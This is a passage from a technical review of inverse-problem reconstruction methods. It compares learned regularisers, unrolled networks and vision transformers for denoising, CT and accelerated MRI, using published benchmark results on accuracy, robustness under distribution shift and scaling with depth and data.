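where α sets the balance between the two terms. A standard optimiser then runs until it converges, instead of stopping after a fixed number of layers. What anyone can prove about the result depends on the shape of R.

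A convex R gives the strongest guarantee because it makes the whole objective convex, so every local minimum is a global one. The convex ridge regulariser applies 64 learned filters to the image and sums a convex penalty on their outputs. Total variation, the classical hand-designed choice, has the same form but uses two fixed filters that take differences between neighbouring pixels.

A weakly convex R may curve downwards slightly. In denoising, A is the identity, and the data term curves upwards equally in all directions, enough to keep the sum convex. In few-angle CT, some changes to the image hardly affect the data, so the data term cannot offset R's downward curvature in those directions.

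Gradient-step denoisers relax the constraint further. They use R(x) = ½ ‖x − U(x)‖², where U is a large image network, so R is small for images that U barely changes. The objective remains explicit, and a suitable optimiser provably reaches a stationary point, where the slope is zero, but better solutions may exist. An unconstrained denoiser outputs an image without an explicit objective.

Hertrich, Wong and colleagues (2025) implemented many of these methods in a common code base for *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems*. The table gives their results for removing Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 from 68 greyscale photographs with pixel values between 0 and 1. For each learned regulariser, it shows the result from the best training method.

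| Method | Guarantee when denoising | Trained parameters | PSNR (dB) | Gain over row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Global minimum | None | 27.30 | – |
| Convex ridge regulariser | Global minimum | 15,000 | 28.01 | 0.71 |
| Weakly convex ridge regulariser | Global minimum | 15,000 | 28.60 | 0.59 |
| Regulariser of gradient-step form | Stationary point | 4 million | 29.27 | 0.67 |
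| DRUNet, unconstrained | None | 32.6 million | 29.41 | 0.14 |

DRUNet scores 1.40 dB higher than the convex regulariser, which leaves 38% more squared error. The 0.59 dB gap between the two ridge regularisers is the cleanest measure of the performance lost to convexity, because they have the same filters and the same number of parameters. More parameters alone did not close that gap. A convex neural network with 26,000 parameters reached only 27.90 dB, and adding layers did not improve it significantly, although Hertrich and colleagues leave open whether a different convex design would do better.

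The other two steps change the network's size as well as its guarantee. The gradient-step regulariser has over 250 times as many parameters as the ridge regularisers, though another non-convex design came within 0.03 dB of it with only 400,000 parameters. DRUNet is eight times larger than the gradient-step regulariser and had a larger training set, so some of its 0.14 dB lead may come from size and data rather than from dropping the objective.

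Large regularisers also take a lot of computation to train. The best results came from bilevel learning, which adjusts R according to the error of the finished reconstruction and so has to run the optimiser during training. The faster of two bilevel methods took 13.3 hours for the gradient-step regulariser and half an hour for the convex one. Hertrich and colleagues also trained both with a method that needs less computation because it never runs the optimiser. The gradient-step regulariser's accuracy then fell from 29.27 to 27.61 dB, below the convex regulariser's, which fell by only 0.07 dB to 27.94 dB.

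In CT, keeping the objective did not measurably reduce reconstruction quality. Hertrich and colleagues simulated scans from 60 angles and trained on 3,522 images. The gradient-step regulariser scored 33.72 dB, and the learned primal-dual network, an unrolled network without a convergence guarantee, scored 33.71 dB. A U-Net with 34.5 million parameters, which cleans up a simple direct reconstruction, scored 33.03 dB. The convex regulariser scored 32.30 dB, so requiring convexity still reduced quality. All the unconstrained networks in this study are convolutional, so they also build in an assumption about images, and the U-Net might catch up with more training scans.

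An explicit regulariser also carries over to other instruments more easily than a network trained end to end for one instrument, because A appears only in the data term. Hertrich and colleagues took regularisers trained on noisy photographs and inserted them into the CT objective, adjusting only two parameters on five CT images. The gradient-step regulariser reached 33.11 dB, slightly above the U-Net trained on CT. The convex regulariser scored 0.13 dB lower than its CT-trained version.

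None of these guarantees ensures that the reconstruction matches the original. In a noisy photograph of a castle, the two most accurate regularisers produced sharp, attractive windows that differed significantly from the real ones.

### How many layers the data support

The right number of steps to unroll turns out to depend on the amount of training data. Atchadé, Liu and Zhu (2025), in *A statistical perspective on algorithm unrolling models for inverse problems*, analysed a network that alternates a gradient step, using the known A, with a small network that replaces the shrinkage step. The small network has the same weights at every step. For K steps and n training examples, their bound on the error is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

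error ≤ K^(1 + β/2) × n^(−1/(2 + β))

The exponent β describes how quickly the small network must grow to approximate the ideal shrinkage step more accurately. The bound holds if K is at least on the order of log n / log(1/ρ), where ρ is the factor by which each step of the ideal algorithm reduces the distance to its solution.

Stopping after K steps leaves an error proportional to ρ^K, which falls as K grows. But each learned step is slightly wrong, and these mistakes add up in proportion to K. With n examples the statistical error is at least of the order of 1/√n, so there is little point in reducing the stopping error below that. If ρ = 0.5 and the starting error is 1, then 10,000 examples justify about 7 steps and a million justify only about 10.

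For a sparse signal, a tiny network can compute the shrinkage step exactly, so β = 0 and the bound becomes K/√n, the usual rate for estimating a fixed number of parameters. At the other extreme, β can equal the number of unknowns. For an image of 16 × 16 pixels, the exponent of n is then −1/258, and the bound hardly falls with any realistic amount of data. The corresponding worst-case rate for methods that ignore A is n^(−1/(2 + m)), where m is the number of measurements. In this general case, unrolling has the better bound only when there are more measurements than unknowns, which excludes most compressed sensing.

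The bound suggests that extra layers cause overfitting but does not prove it, because Atchadé and colleagues have no matching lower bound. The bound also concerns error on the training observations, so they measured error on new data, using simulated blurred images of 16 × 16 pixels. Test error fell with depth and then rose, and the best depth was greater with 50,000 examples than with 500. The unrolled networks also beat a feedforward convolutional network without A, which had 136,641 parameters compared with their 18,881. On 20,000 blurred photographs of faces, accuracy got worse at 8 steps. Test error alone cannot show whether the deeper networks overfitted or were harder to train.

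Difficulty in training can produce the same pattern. In *Comprehensive Examination of Unrolled Networks for Solving Linear Inverse Problems*, Eric Chen, Xi Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the main design choices one at a time. They reconstructed 50 × 50 pixel images from random measurements, using a convolutional network after each gradient step. With 40% as many measurements as pixels, an unrolled gradient descent trained only on the error of its final output fell from 30.85 dB at 5 steps to 30.33 dB at 30. When they trained it on the summed errors of all steps, it scored 31.33 dB at 5 steps, 32.52 dB at 15 and 32.33 dB at 30. Changing the loss removed most of the decline with depth, although accuracy still levelled off.

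The loss mattered more than the choice of algorithm for some networks, as these results for 30 steps at the same measurement rate show.

| Unrolled algorithm | PSNR, loss on last step (dB) | PSNR, loss on all steps (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 30.33 | 32.33 |
| Nesterov's accelerated method | 29.95 | 31.15 |
| Approximate message passing | 22.66 | 32.87 |
| Learned combination of all past gradients | 31.31 | 34.05 |

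Nesterov's method provably converges faster than gradient descent on convex problems, but its unrolled version was less accurate here. A proof about the original algorithm is therefore a poor guide to which unrolled network will be best. The most accurate design includes the other three as special cases and learns how to combine the gradients. Adding the learned module's output to its input, instead of replacing the image, raised that design's result to 34.86 dB. Increasing each module from 5 to 15 intermediate layers added only 0.09 dB.

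### Whether trained layers still act as steps

Each layer of an unrolled network corresponds to a step of an optimiser, but ordinary training scores only the final output. Eric Chen and colleagues recorded the accuracy after every step. In a 30-step version of their most flexible design, trained on the final output alone, the image after 20 steps was only marginally better than after the first, and nearly all the improvement came in the last ten. When the loss covered all steps, the image improved steadily before levelling off. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the unrolled form alone did not make the layers behave like successive steps of a solver.

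In the LISTA experiment, by contrast, the trained matrices moved towards the coupling that convergence requires, even though nothing forced them to. LISTA's layers contain only matrices and a threshold, and the signals were actually sparse. With a convolutional network after each gradient step, there are far more ways to reach a good final image without producing good intermediate ones.

Steady improvement in PSNR is also different from descent on an objective. PSNR measures the distance to the true image, which is unavailable for a new scan, whereas an optimiser lowers a quantity that a user can compute. For many unrolled networks, it is unclear what that quantity would be. As Hertrich and colleagues explain, a learned denoiser corresponds to a regulariser only under certain conditions on its architecture, and a standard convolutional module may not meet them. A user can still check whether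 ‖Ax − y‖ falls from layer to layer, but this covers only the data-fit term of the objective, which an image can also lower by fitting the noise.

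## MRI reconstruction: unrolled networks against a plain vision transformer

Unrolled networks for MRI have no convergence guarantee, and researchers judge them by accuracy. On scans like those in its training set, a plain vision transformer has about 12% more squared error than E2E-VarNet, a widely used unrolled network. On scans from other machines and body parts, the two perform about equally, and an unrolled network without one of E2E-VarNet's components performs clearly better than both.

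### What the scanner measures

An MRI scanner records k-space, the Fourier transform of the image, in which each entry gives the strength and phase of one spatial frequency. Entries near the centre describe coarse shapes, and entries further out describe fine detail. The scanner fills k-space line by line, so skipping lines shortens the scan. At fourfold acceleration it records a quarter of the lines, usually including a fully sampled band at the centre. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (Lin and Heckel, 2023) uses fourfold acceleration in its experiments because radiologists tend to reject reconstructions from faster scans.

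Setting the missing entries to zero and applying the inverse Fourier transform gives an image with aliasing, in which shifted copies of the anatomy overlap. If the scanner skips every other line, for example, the image contains two copies, offset by half its width or height, which reconstruction has to separate.

Most modern scanners have several receiver coils, and each picks up some regions more strongly than others. A sensitivity map Sᵢ describes how strongly coil i responds to each point. Following Sriram, Zbontar and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Variational Networks for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, the data from coil i are

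kᵢ = M F(Sᵢ x) + noise

where x is the image, F is the Fourier transform and M is a mask that sets the skipped lines to zero.

The coils help undo aliasing because they weight the overlapping points differently. Suppose two points with brightness p = 1 and q = 0.5 fold onto each other. Coil 1 has sensitivities of 1 and 0.2 to them, and coil 2 has 0.2 and 1. The coils then measure 1.1 and 0.7, and solving two equations recovers p and q. But if the map for coil 1 wrongly gives its sensitivity to the second point as 0.4, the solution becomes p = 0.89 and q = 0.52. Under the wrong map, these values reproduce both measurements exactly, so comparing them with the data does not reveal the error.

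The maps are the part of the physics that engineers don't know in advance. Xin, Ye and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Deep Unrolled Model for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* that the maps change with the patient's position. Software therefore has to estimate them for every scan, usually from the centre of k-space.

### One cascade of E2E-VarNet

E2E-VarNet, the end-to-end variational network that Sriram and colleagues introduced, has 12 cascades. Each one updates the k-space of all coils:

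k(t+1) = k(t) − η(t) × M( k(t) − k̃ ) + G( k(t) )

Here k̃ is the measured data and η(t) is a learned step. The middle term is data consistency. If an entry is currently 5, the scanner measured 4 and the step is 0.5, this term moves the entry to 4.5. The mask makes the term zero wherever the scanner skipped a line. At fourfold acceleration, three quarters of the entries therefore receive no correction from the data, and the refinement G has to supply them. G consists of five operations:

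1. The inverse Fourier transform turns each coil's k-space into an image xᵢ.
2. The coil images are combined into one, x = Σ Sᵢ* xᵢ, where the star denotes the complex conjugate.
3. A U-Net computes a refinement of this image.
4. Multiplying the refinement by each Sᵢ gives the change that each coil would have recorded.
5. The Fourier transform takes these changes back to k-space.

A separate U-Net estimates the coil sensitivity maps before the first cascade. After the last cascade, the network transforms each coil's k-space into an image and combines the images by taking the root of the sum of squares over coils at every pixel.

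| Part of the network | Origin |
|---|---|
| Fourier transform and mask | Known exactly |
| Formulas for combining and separating coils | Known physics |
| Sensitivity maps in those formulas | Estimate by a trained U-Net, 0.5 million parameters |
| Refinements | Trained U-Nets, about 29.5 million parameters in total |
| Step η | One trained number per cascade |

### From small filters to transformers

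Hammernik, Klatzer and colleagues (2017) presented the original variational network in *Learning a Variational Network for Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI Data*. It had only about 150,000 parameters and took its sensitivity maps from a classical algorithm. Sriram and colleagues changed it into E2E-VarNet in three steps and measured the effect of each on knee scans, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical.

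| Network | SSIM, fourfold, evenly spaced lines | SSIM, eightfold, random lines |
|---|---|---|
| Original variational network | 0.818 | 0.762 |
| With U-Nets as learned modules | 0.919 | 0.870 |
| Updating k-space instead of the image | 0.922 | 0.871 |
| With learned sensitivity maps (E2E-VarNet) | 0.923 | 0.878 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the U-Nets, the part the algorithm does not specify. Learning the maps added little at fourfold acceleration but more at eightfold, where fewer central lines are available and the classical estimates are poor.

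Even so, an unrolled network reconstructs images much more accurately than a U-Net on its own. On eightfold accelerated knee scans, *HUMUS-Net* (Fabian, Tinaz and Soltanolkotabi, 2023) reports 34.7 dB for a U-Net with 214 million parameters and 36.9 dB for E2E-VarNet, which has 30 million. The U-Net's normalised squared error was 48% higher.

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Lin and Heckel (2022), in *Vision Transformers Enable Fast and Robust Accelerated MRI*, trained one to turn an aliased image into a clean one. It matched the U-Net's accuracy on fastMRI, a public collection of MRI scans, while running faster and using less memory. Pre-training on ordinary photographs greatly reduced the number of scans it needed. With only 100 MRI training images, the pre-trained transformer significantly outperformed pre-trained convolutional networks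 and the best MRI methods of the time. This weakens the argument for building in knowledge when data are scarce, since a generic network can learn much of what it needs from other kinds of image.

A plain vision transformer has generic layers but still uses some physics. An inverse Fourier transform produces its input image, so it does not have to learn that transform. But it has no data-consistency step, so it never compares its output with the measurements.

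HUMUS-Net combines transformer layers with convolutions inside the cascades. On the knee scans it reached 37.0 dB with 109 million parameters, barely above E2E-VarNet, and a version with 228 million reached 37.3 dB. Fabian and colleagues also compared SwinIR, a general-purpose image transformer, with an unrolled version of itself. Both had to fit into 16 GB of GPU memory. SwinIR alone scored an SSIM of 0.934 and the unrolled version 0.932, because unrolling left room for only a much smaller transformer in each cascade. E2E-VarNet scored 0.943. The dataset had only 20 scans and the standard errors were 0.006 to 0.008, so these differences are uncertain. The comparison does illustrate that unrolling needs memory that isn't reflected in parameter counts. As Heckel and colleagues point out, training has to hold every cascade in memory at once, unless it recomputes intermediate results, which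 takes more computation.

### The UEPS benchmark

In *UEPS*, Zhou, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained a U-Net, a plain vision transformer (ViT), E2E-VarNet and their own unrolled network, also called UEPS, on 70,748 brain slices from fastMRI. Without further training, they tested the networks on other fastMRI brain scans and on ten datasets with distribution shifts, which include other body parts, viewing directions, scanner brands and numbers of coils, and magnetic fields from 0.3 to 7 tesla. All tests used fourfold acceleration. The table gives PSNR in dB, with a single average for the five AHEAD test sets, which come from the same 20 people.

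| Test data | U-Net | ViT | E2E-VarNet | UEPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastMRI brain, as in training | 40.58 | 41.42 | 41.93 | 41.87 |
| fastMRI knee | 35.98 | 39.89 | 38.40 | 40.07 |
| Stanford 2D, various body parts | 36.31 | 38.84 | 38.54 | 40.52 |
| M4Raw, brain at 0.3 tesla | 35.37 | 36.37 | 35.62 | 37.47 |
| CC-359, brain, axial view | 29.09 | 30.99 | 31.27 | 32.72 |
| CC-359, brain, sagittal view | 27.36 | 31.98 | 32.86 | 34.45 |
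| AHEAD, brain at 7 tesla | 32.99 | 34.92 | 35.33 | 38.46 |
| Average of the ten shifted sets | 32.91 | 35.27 | 35.33 | 37.75 |

On the training distribution, the ViT is 0.51 dB behind E2E-VarNet, which corresponds to 12% more squared error. The U-Net has 36% more. UEPS and E2E-VarNet are practically tied.

Averaged over the ten shifted sets, E2E-VarNet's lead over the ViT shrinks to 0.06 dB, or 1% in squared error. But five of those sets come from AHEAD and two from CC-359, and if each of the five datasets counts once, the ViT leads by 36.30 dB to 35.99 dB. On knee scans the ViT leads by 1.49 dB, which means E2E-VarNet has about 41% more squared error. UEPS beats both on every shifted set, and on average each of them has about 75% more squared error than UEPS.

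Zhou and colleagues also tested two more recent unrolled networks, PDAC and NoVar. These scored 41.03 and 40.70 dB on the training distribution, both below the ViT, and averaged 35.43 and 34.21 dB on the shifted sets. Under distribution shift, unrolled networks therefore differ from one another far more than E2E-VarNet differs from the ViT. Two methods that fit each scan separately, without any training data, averaged 32.35 and 33.69 dB, so avoiding training did not solve the problem of distribution shift.

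Zhou and colleagues developed UEPS themselves, and they kept the competing networks' original architectures instead of matching them to its size. UEPS has about 120 million parameters, four times as many as E2E-VarNet, and the ViT's size is not reported. But size explains only part of the lead over E2E-VarNet. In a separate comparison, a UEPS with 30 million parameters averaged 37.57 dB over all eleven test sets, despite a shorter training run. E2E-VarNet averaged 35.93 dB on the same sets, and the full UEPS averaged 38.13 dB.

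### Removing the coil maps

UEPS does without sensitivity maps. Each cascade applies the learned module to every coil image separately and then applies data consistency:

- refined image of coil i = xᵢ + module(xᵢ)
- k-space of coil i = F(refined image), corrected towards the measurements

The coils are combined only in the final root-sum-of-squares step. This discards the information in the differences between coils, which was needed to solve the two-point example above. It also takes more computation, because the module runs once per coil.

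To isolate the effect of this change, Zhou and colleagues compared E2E-VarNet with a coil-by-coil network that uses no sensitivity maps and lacks UEPS's other features. The two were almost equally accurate on the training distribution, at 41.93 dB for E2E-VarNet and 41.90 dB for the coil-by-coil network. On the shifted sets, E2E-VarNet reached 35.33 dB and the coil-by-coil network 37.54 dB, which means that E2E-VarNet had 66% more squared error.

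Errors in E2E-VarNet's coil sensitivity maps may explain this. With correct maps, combining fully sampled coil images should reproduce the root-sum-of-squares image. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues measured how closely E2E-VarNet's maps came to this and did the same for BART, a software package that estimates maps with a classical algorithm. E2E-VarNet's maps were 0.67 dB worse than BART's on the training distribution and 3.55 dB worse on the shifted sets. In the examples they show, the reconstruction failed in the same regions where the maps were wrong.

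The coil physics in E2E-VarNet is correct, so the damage comes from the sensitivity maps that the network estimates. Every refinement passes through these maps twice per cascade, and no later module can bypass them. UEPS keeps data consistency, which uses only the mask, the Fourier transform and the measurements, all of which remain exact on a new scanner. The result therefore doesn't show that a generic network is more robust or that knowledge of the coils is harmful. Testing E2E-VarNet with BART's maps would separate these explanations, but Zhou and colleagues did not include that test. Earlier results from Sriram and colleagues suggest that such a network would lose little at fourfold acceleration.

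Bad maps probably don't fully explain UEPS's lead over E2E-VarNet. The lead is largest, at 3.53 dB, on AHEAD, where the learned maps fall furthest behind BART's. But on M4Raw the learned maps are only 0.90 dB worse than BART's, and UEPS still leads by 1.85 dB. The ablation's description also doesn't specify the learned module in the coil-by-coil network. If it was a vision transformer instead of a U-Net, some of the 2.21 dB would be due to the module.

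### Physics inside the transformer

The learned modules in UEPS are vision transformers, adapted to MRI partly through progressive resolution. Its four cascades work in turn on images of 64, 128, 256 and 320 pixels per side. The first uses only the centre of k-space, where reconstruction is easier because the scanner skipped fewer lines. To enlarge the image, the network adds the next ring of k-space and fills it with real measurements where they exist, whereas an ordinary network has to interpolate the added detail.

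The second is sparse attention. Skipping lines in one direction of k-space causes aliasing along one axis of the image. When Zhou and colleagues left attention unrestricted, the trained transformer attended mostly along this axis. They then built this pattern into most of the higher-resolution layers, where each patch attends only to its own row and the two adjacent rows. The transformer in the molecule experiments had also learned a restriction that designers usually impose.

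Together these features cut the running time by 61%, while average PSNR over all eleven test sets rose only slightly, from 37.90 to 38.13 dB, so the constraints mainly saved computation here. The best general-purpose sparse attention pattern reached 38.01 dB at the same model size, so the MRI-specific pattern matters less than the full PSNR gain suggests.

### How much of the algorithm remains

UEPS keeps the data-consistency step and the repetition. Other designs loosen the update rule differently. Xin and colleagues started from an optimiser that adapts its step to each pixel, but replaced the adaptation formula with a network. This network receives the current image, the ingredients of the data-fit gradient and a learned memory of earlier cascades, and is trained to use them.

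The cascades do not necessarily improve the image at each step either. *FLAT* (Qi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that image quality in unrolled MRI networks is typically unstable from one cascade to the next. Training the network so that its intermediate images followed a prescribed path towards the final one removed the instability and improved the final image.

Checking the reconstruction against the measurements seems harder to give up. *One Block Is Enough* (2026) repeats a single transformer block with tied weights. The version without data-consistency inputs oscillated between iterations and performed worst in the paper's comparison.

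### Independent comparisons

Lin and Heckel (2023) trained U-Nets, vision transformers and E2E-VarNets on the same data and, unlike Zhou and colleagues, concluded that the training data largely determine robustness, whatever the architecture. For networks trained on the same data, accuracy on shifted scans followed a straight line when plotted against accuracy on the training distribution. On this account, a better architecture improves accuracy on shifted scans only as much as its accuracy on the training distribution would predict. Training on more diverse data raised accuracy on shifted scans above this line without reducing accuracy on the original distribution.

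The coil-by-coil network is an exception to this pattern, because it gained 2.21 dB on shifted scans but nothing on the training distribution. The two findings are compatible, since none of the three architectures in the earlier study isolates the effect of the maps. But they limit what we can conclude from the UEPS benchmark about networks in practice. All its networks were trained on one dataset, and Lin and Heckel show a CC-359 scan on which an E2E-VarNet trained only on fastMRI brains produces severe artefacts, while one trained on a diverse collection produces fewer. It is unclear how much of UEPS's advantage would remain if the networks were trained on diverse data.

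A test on portable scanners avoids the problem of the maps, because these machines usually have a single coil. *Physics-Informed Deep Unrolled Network for Portable MR Image Reconstruction* (Ilıcak, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes an unrolled network with 1.56 million parameters, trained on high-field scans that had been degraded to resemble portable ones. The paper reports better reconstructions than existing methods, including a U-Net and a ViT, on both simulated data and real scans from a 47-millitesla machine. The designers were again testing their own network, but it is small enough that capacity is unlikely to explain the result.

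The ablations also show that knowledge about the measurements helped more than a better optimisation algorithm. The network scored 32.81 dB without a module that exploits a known symmetry of k-space. With the module, it scored 33.07 dB without momentum, a standard way to speed up an optimiser, and 33.11 dB with momentum.

The review *Advancing MRI Reconstruction* (2025) likewise concludes that unrolled networks outperform end-to-end networks while using fewer parameters, but notes that they can take longer to train and run. There still seems to be no comparison of an unrolled network and a plain vision transformer with both parameters and compute matched.

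### When the sampling pattern changes

Unrolled networks should handle a new sampling pattern better than a plain vision transformer. E2E-VarNet receives the mask with every scan and uses it in each data-consistency step, whereas a plain vision transformer receives only the aliased image and has to infer which lines are missing. However, the U-Nets inside E2E-VarNet were trained on aliasing from the training masks, so they may estimate the missing entries poorly under a new mask, and correcting the measured entries exactly does not fix those estimates.

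The experiments so far do not show how large the advantage is. Zhou and colleagues trained and tested at one acceleration factor and say they did not test unseen masks or factors. Sriram and colleagues found that their networks ranked in the same order for two types of mask and three acceleration factors, but they compared only unrolled networks.

UEPS could itself be vulnerable to such a change. Its sparse attention is designed for aliasing along one axis, but Ilıcak and colleagues skip samples in two directions, which causes aliasing along both. The full-attention layers might partly compensate, but a designer would probably have to choose a new attention pattern and retrain the network, although the data-consistency step would need only the new mask.

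## How unrolled MRI networks scale with depth, data and range of scans

Unrolled MRI networks become more accurate with more cascades, larger learned modules and more varied training scans. Generic transformers also improve with scale, and it is still uncertain which improves faster. In the most direct comparison so far, E2E-VarNet performed about as well as a transformer on fastMRI brain scans but worse on scans from other machines and of other body parts.

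### Where extra training images stop helping

Klug and Heckel (2023), in *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction*, measured how accuracy depends on the number of training images, picking the best network size for each number. Their most detailed results are for removing noise from photographs. They trained U-Nets and SwinIR, the general-purpose image transformer, on 100 to 100,000 photographs and fitted

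accuracy = coefficient × (number of images)^exponent

In each case the curve starts fairly steep and then flattens.

| Task and network | Accuracy measure | Exponent, few images | Exponent, many images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, U-Net | PSNR | 0.0048 | 0.0019 |
| Denoising, SwinIR | PSNR | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| Fourfold accelerated MRI, U-Net | SSIM | 0.0072 | 0.0026 |

The U-Net's scaling curve bends at about 6,000 photographs in denoising and between 2,500 and 5,000 images in MRI. The exponents are small partly because PSNR is a logarithmic measure. At 32 dB, an exponent of 0.0048 means that ten times as many photographs add 0.36 dB, which reduces squared error by 8%. With an exponent of 0.0019, they add 0.14 dB, which reduces squared error by 3%.

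SwinIR was more accurate than the U-Net, and more data hardly changes the gap because the two networks' scaling exponents are nearly equal. Klug and Heckel estimate that the U-Net would need about 150 million photographs, 1,500 times their largest training set, to match the best SwinIR. They call this estimate optimistic because it assumes that the U-Net's scaling curve flattens no further. On the fitted curve, the additional photographs would improve the U-Net by only about 0.45 dB.

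They attribute the flattening to an error floor, and they prove that one exists for a much simpler denoiser, a single matrix. The signals lie in an unknown d-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space, and the noise has variance σ². Even the best matrix has an error of σ²/(1 + σ²), because some of the noise falls inside the subspace and looks like signal. If the denoiser has to estimate the subspace from N noisy examples, then with high probability

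error ≤ σ²/(1 + σ²) + c × (d + nσ²) × log n / N

where c is a constant. For σ² = 0.1 the first term is 0.09 whatever the value of N, while the second falls tenfold whenever N grows tenfold. Once the second term is much smaller than the first, the total hardly moves. Nobody knows the floor for a deep network, so the theory makes the flattening plausible without showing how close these networks are to their limit.

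Neither the U-Net nor SwinIR is unrolled, so the experiment does not test the effect of a built-in algorithm. The MRI networks were also trained and tested on brain images of a single contrast. Klug and Heckel point out that larger and more diverse training sets might still improve accuracy on other kinds of scan.

### Deeper chains of cascades

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SDUM*, scaled an unrolled network instead. SDUM, the Scalable Deep Unrolled Model, reconstructs heart scans, a difficult case because one examination combines a dozen or more types of scan with different contrasts and sampling patterns. Each cascade has four parts:

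- A U-Net estimates the coil sensitivity maps anew from the current image.
- The data-consistency step corrects the image, with a learned weight for each position in k-space.
- Restormer, a transformer designed for image restoration, refines the result. Its attention compares feature channels instead of pixels, which saves computation, and it also contains convolutions.
- A conditioning vector, which encodes the cascade's position in the chain and the scan protocol, shifts the activations in every Restormer block.

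Wang and colleagues trained versions with 1 to 18 cascades and tested them on the multi-centre track of CMRxRecon2025, a cardiac MRI reconstruction competition.

| Cascades | Parameters (millions) | PSNR (dB) | Gain per doubling of parameters (dB) | GPUs used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 28.73 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 126 | 30.21 | 0.93 | 16 |
| 6 | 253 | 32.09 | 1.88 | 32 |
| 10 | 422 | 32.54 | 0.61 | 64 |
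| 18 | 759 | 33.18 | 0.75 | 64 |

Wang and colleagues report that PSNR grows linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, with a correlation of 0.986. But the fit uses five points, and the gains shrink as the network deepens. Each doubling of the parameters added an average of 1.3 dB from 1 to 6 cascades, but only 0.7 dB from 6 to 18. The deepest network also had more training, because they built it by training 6 cascades, duplicating the inner ones to make 10, training again, and repeating this to reach 18.

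The parameter count may also be the wrong quantity to plot. Widening a single SDUM cascade from 42 to 79 million parameters raised accuracy by only 0.25 dB. Running one 42-million-parameter cascade three times with the same weights gave 30.07 dB, compared with 30.21 dB for three cascades with separate weights. Repetition accounts for about 1.34 of the 1.48 dB gained between one and three cascades, and the additional parameters account for the remaining 0.14 dB. In this range, SDUM behaves much like a classical iterative algorithm, which gets closer to its answer with each iteration.

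The choice of learned module mattered as much as depth. With six cascades and about the same number of parameters, the network scored 32.09 dB with Restormer, 29.54 dB with DiT (a more generic transformer developed for image generation) and 28.73 dB with U-Nets, which was no better than a single Restormer cascade.

SDUM was tested with only three amounts of training data. It scored 32.72 dB with 40% of the data, 33.05 dB with 80% and 33.18 dB with all of it. The last step added only a quarter more data, so the gains per doubling are 0.33 and 0.40 dB. These show no sign of flattening, although Wang and colleagues describe the returns as diminishing. In SSIM, the improvement corresponds to a scaling exponent of about 0.016, six times the one that Klug and Heckel found for large MRI training sets. Greater variety in SDUM's data is a plausible reason, but the networks and tests also differ.

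### One model for four competition tracks

The four tracks of CMRxRecon2025 test methods on scans from new centres, on several heart diseases, on a 5-tesla scanner and on children. Wang and colleagues used the same 18-cascade network for all four without retraining it.

| Track | SDUM (dB) | Next-best method listed (dB) | Lead (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New centres | 33.18 | 32.92 | 0.26 |
| Several diseases | 33.54 | 33.42 | 0.12 |
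| 5 tesla | 34.23 | 33.82 | 0.40 |
| Children | 33.48 | 32.44 | 1.04 |

An unrolled network can therefore cover a wide range of cardiac scans with one set of weights, and its lead was largest on children, who were absent from its training data. The comparison is mostly informative about unrolled networks, though, because the runner-up in the first three tracks, PromptMR+, is also unrolled, with 32 cascades.

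Some of SDUM's flexibility comes from training on many protocols rather than from the algorithm. Ordinary data consistency works with any sampling pattern. SDUM's version scored 0.43 dB higher than one with a single learned step, but it stores a separate map of weights for each sampling pattern, and its conditioning vector requires a protocol label from a fixed list. A new sampling pattern would have no map or label, so someone would have to retrain the network or fall back on ordinary data consistency.

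SDUM is also not yet one model for the whole body, since Wang and colleagues trained a second network for brains, on fastMRI. It scored 42.6 dB at fourfold acceleration, 1.8 dB more than the best competitor they list. Without further training, it reached 43.57 dB on scans of brain tumour patients that were made on another manufacturer's machine, with a technique absent from its training data.

### Sharing one network along the chain

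Memory limits the number of cascades, because standard training holds them all at once. In *Scalable Unrolled Chains for MRI Reconstruction*, Mëhillaj and Konukoglu (2026) measured 5.9 GB of memory for an E2E-VarNet with 8 cascades and 36.5 GB for one with 50, training on one image at a time. Beyond about 64 cascades, training no longer fitted on a 48 GB graphics card.

Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them cut the memory for 8 cascades to 1.3 GB but made each training step 36% slower. Mëhillaj and Konukoglu's method is both smaller and faster:

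1. Pick one cascade at random and run the whole chain forward.
2. Compare the final image with the true one.
3. Pass the error signal back through the later cascades, storing very little. A convolution needs only its weights for this, and the activation function needs one bit per value. Only the normalisation layers require an approximation.
4. Update the weights using the chosen cascade alone.

Memory then stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 GB from 8 to 50 cascades. But if each cascade has its own network, a longer chain leaves each network with fewer updates. Separate networks trained this way dropped from 29.24 to 29.10 dB when the chain grew from 8 to 15 cascades. Mëhillaj and Konukoglu therefore used weight tying, with one U-Net for all cascades and an added input that encodes the cascade's position.

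Training a shared network in the standard way isolates the effect of sharing. With 8 cascades on eightfold accelerated knee scans, this network scored 29.68 dB with 8 million parameters, compared with 29.54 dB for separate networks with 62 million. The shared network's score varied by only about 0.02 dB across three training runs. Training with the memory-saving method instead lowered its score to 29.58 dB.

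The next table compares longer and wider chains on the same task. The separate networks used standard training, and the shared ones used memory-saving training. Width is the number of channels in the U-Net's first layer.

| Cascades | Width | Separate networks: parameters (millions) | PSNR (dB) | Shared network: parameters (millions) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 62 | 29.54 | 8 | 29.58 |
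| 15 | 32 | 116 | 29.90 | 8 | 29.70 |
| 25 | 32 | 194 | 30.02 | 8 | 29.86 |
| 50 | 32 | – | – | 8 | 30.04 |
| 8 | 96 | 558 | 30.08 | 73 | 30.10 |
| 15 | 96 | 1,047 | 30.13 | 73 | 30.33 |

At a width of 32, the shared network scores up to 0.2 dB lower in the longer chains. At a width of 96, it scores no lower, and with 15 cascades it scores higher. These figures cover only the 2,514 least noisy knee slices. On the other 4,621, the widest shared network and the standard E2E-VarNet score practically the same, at 25.81 and 25.79 dB.

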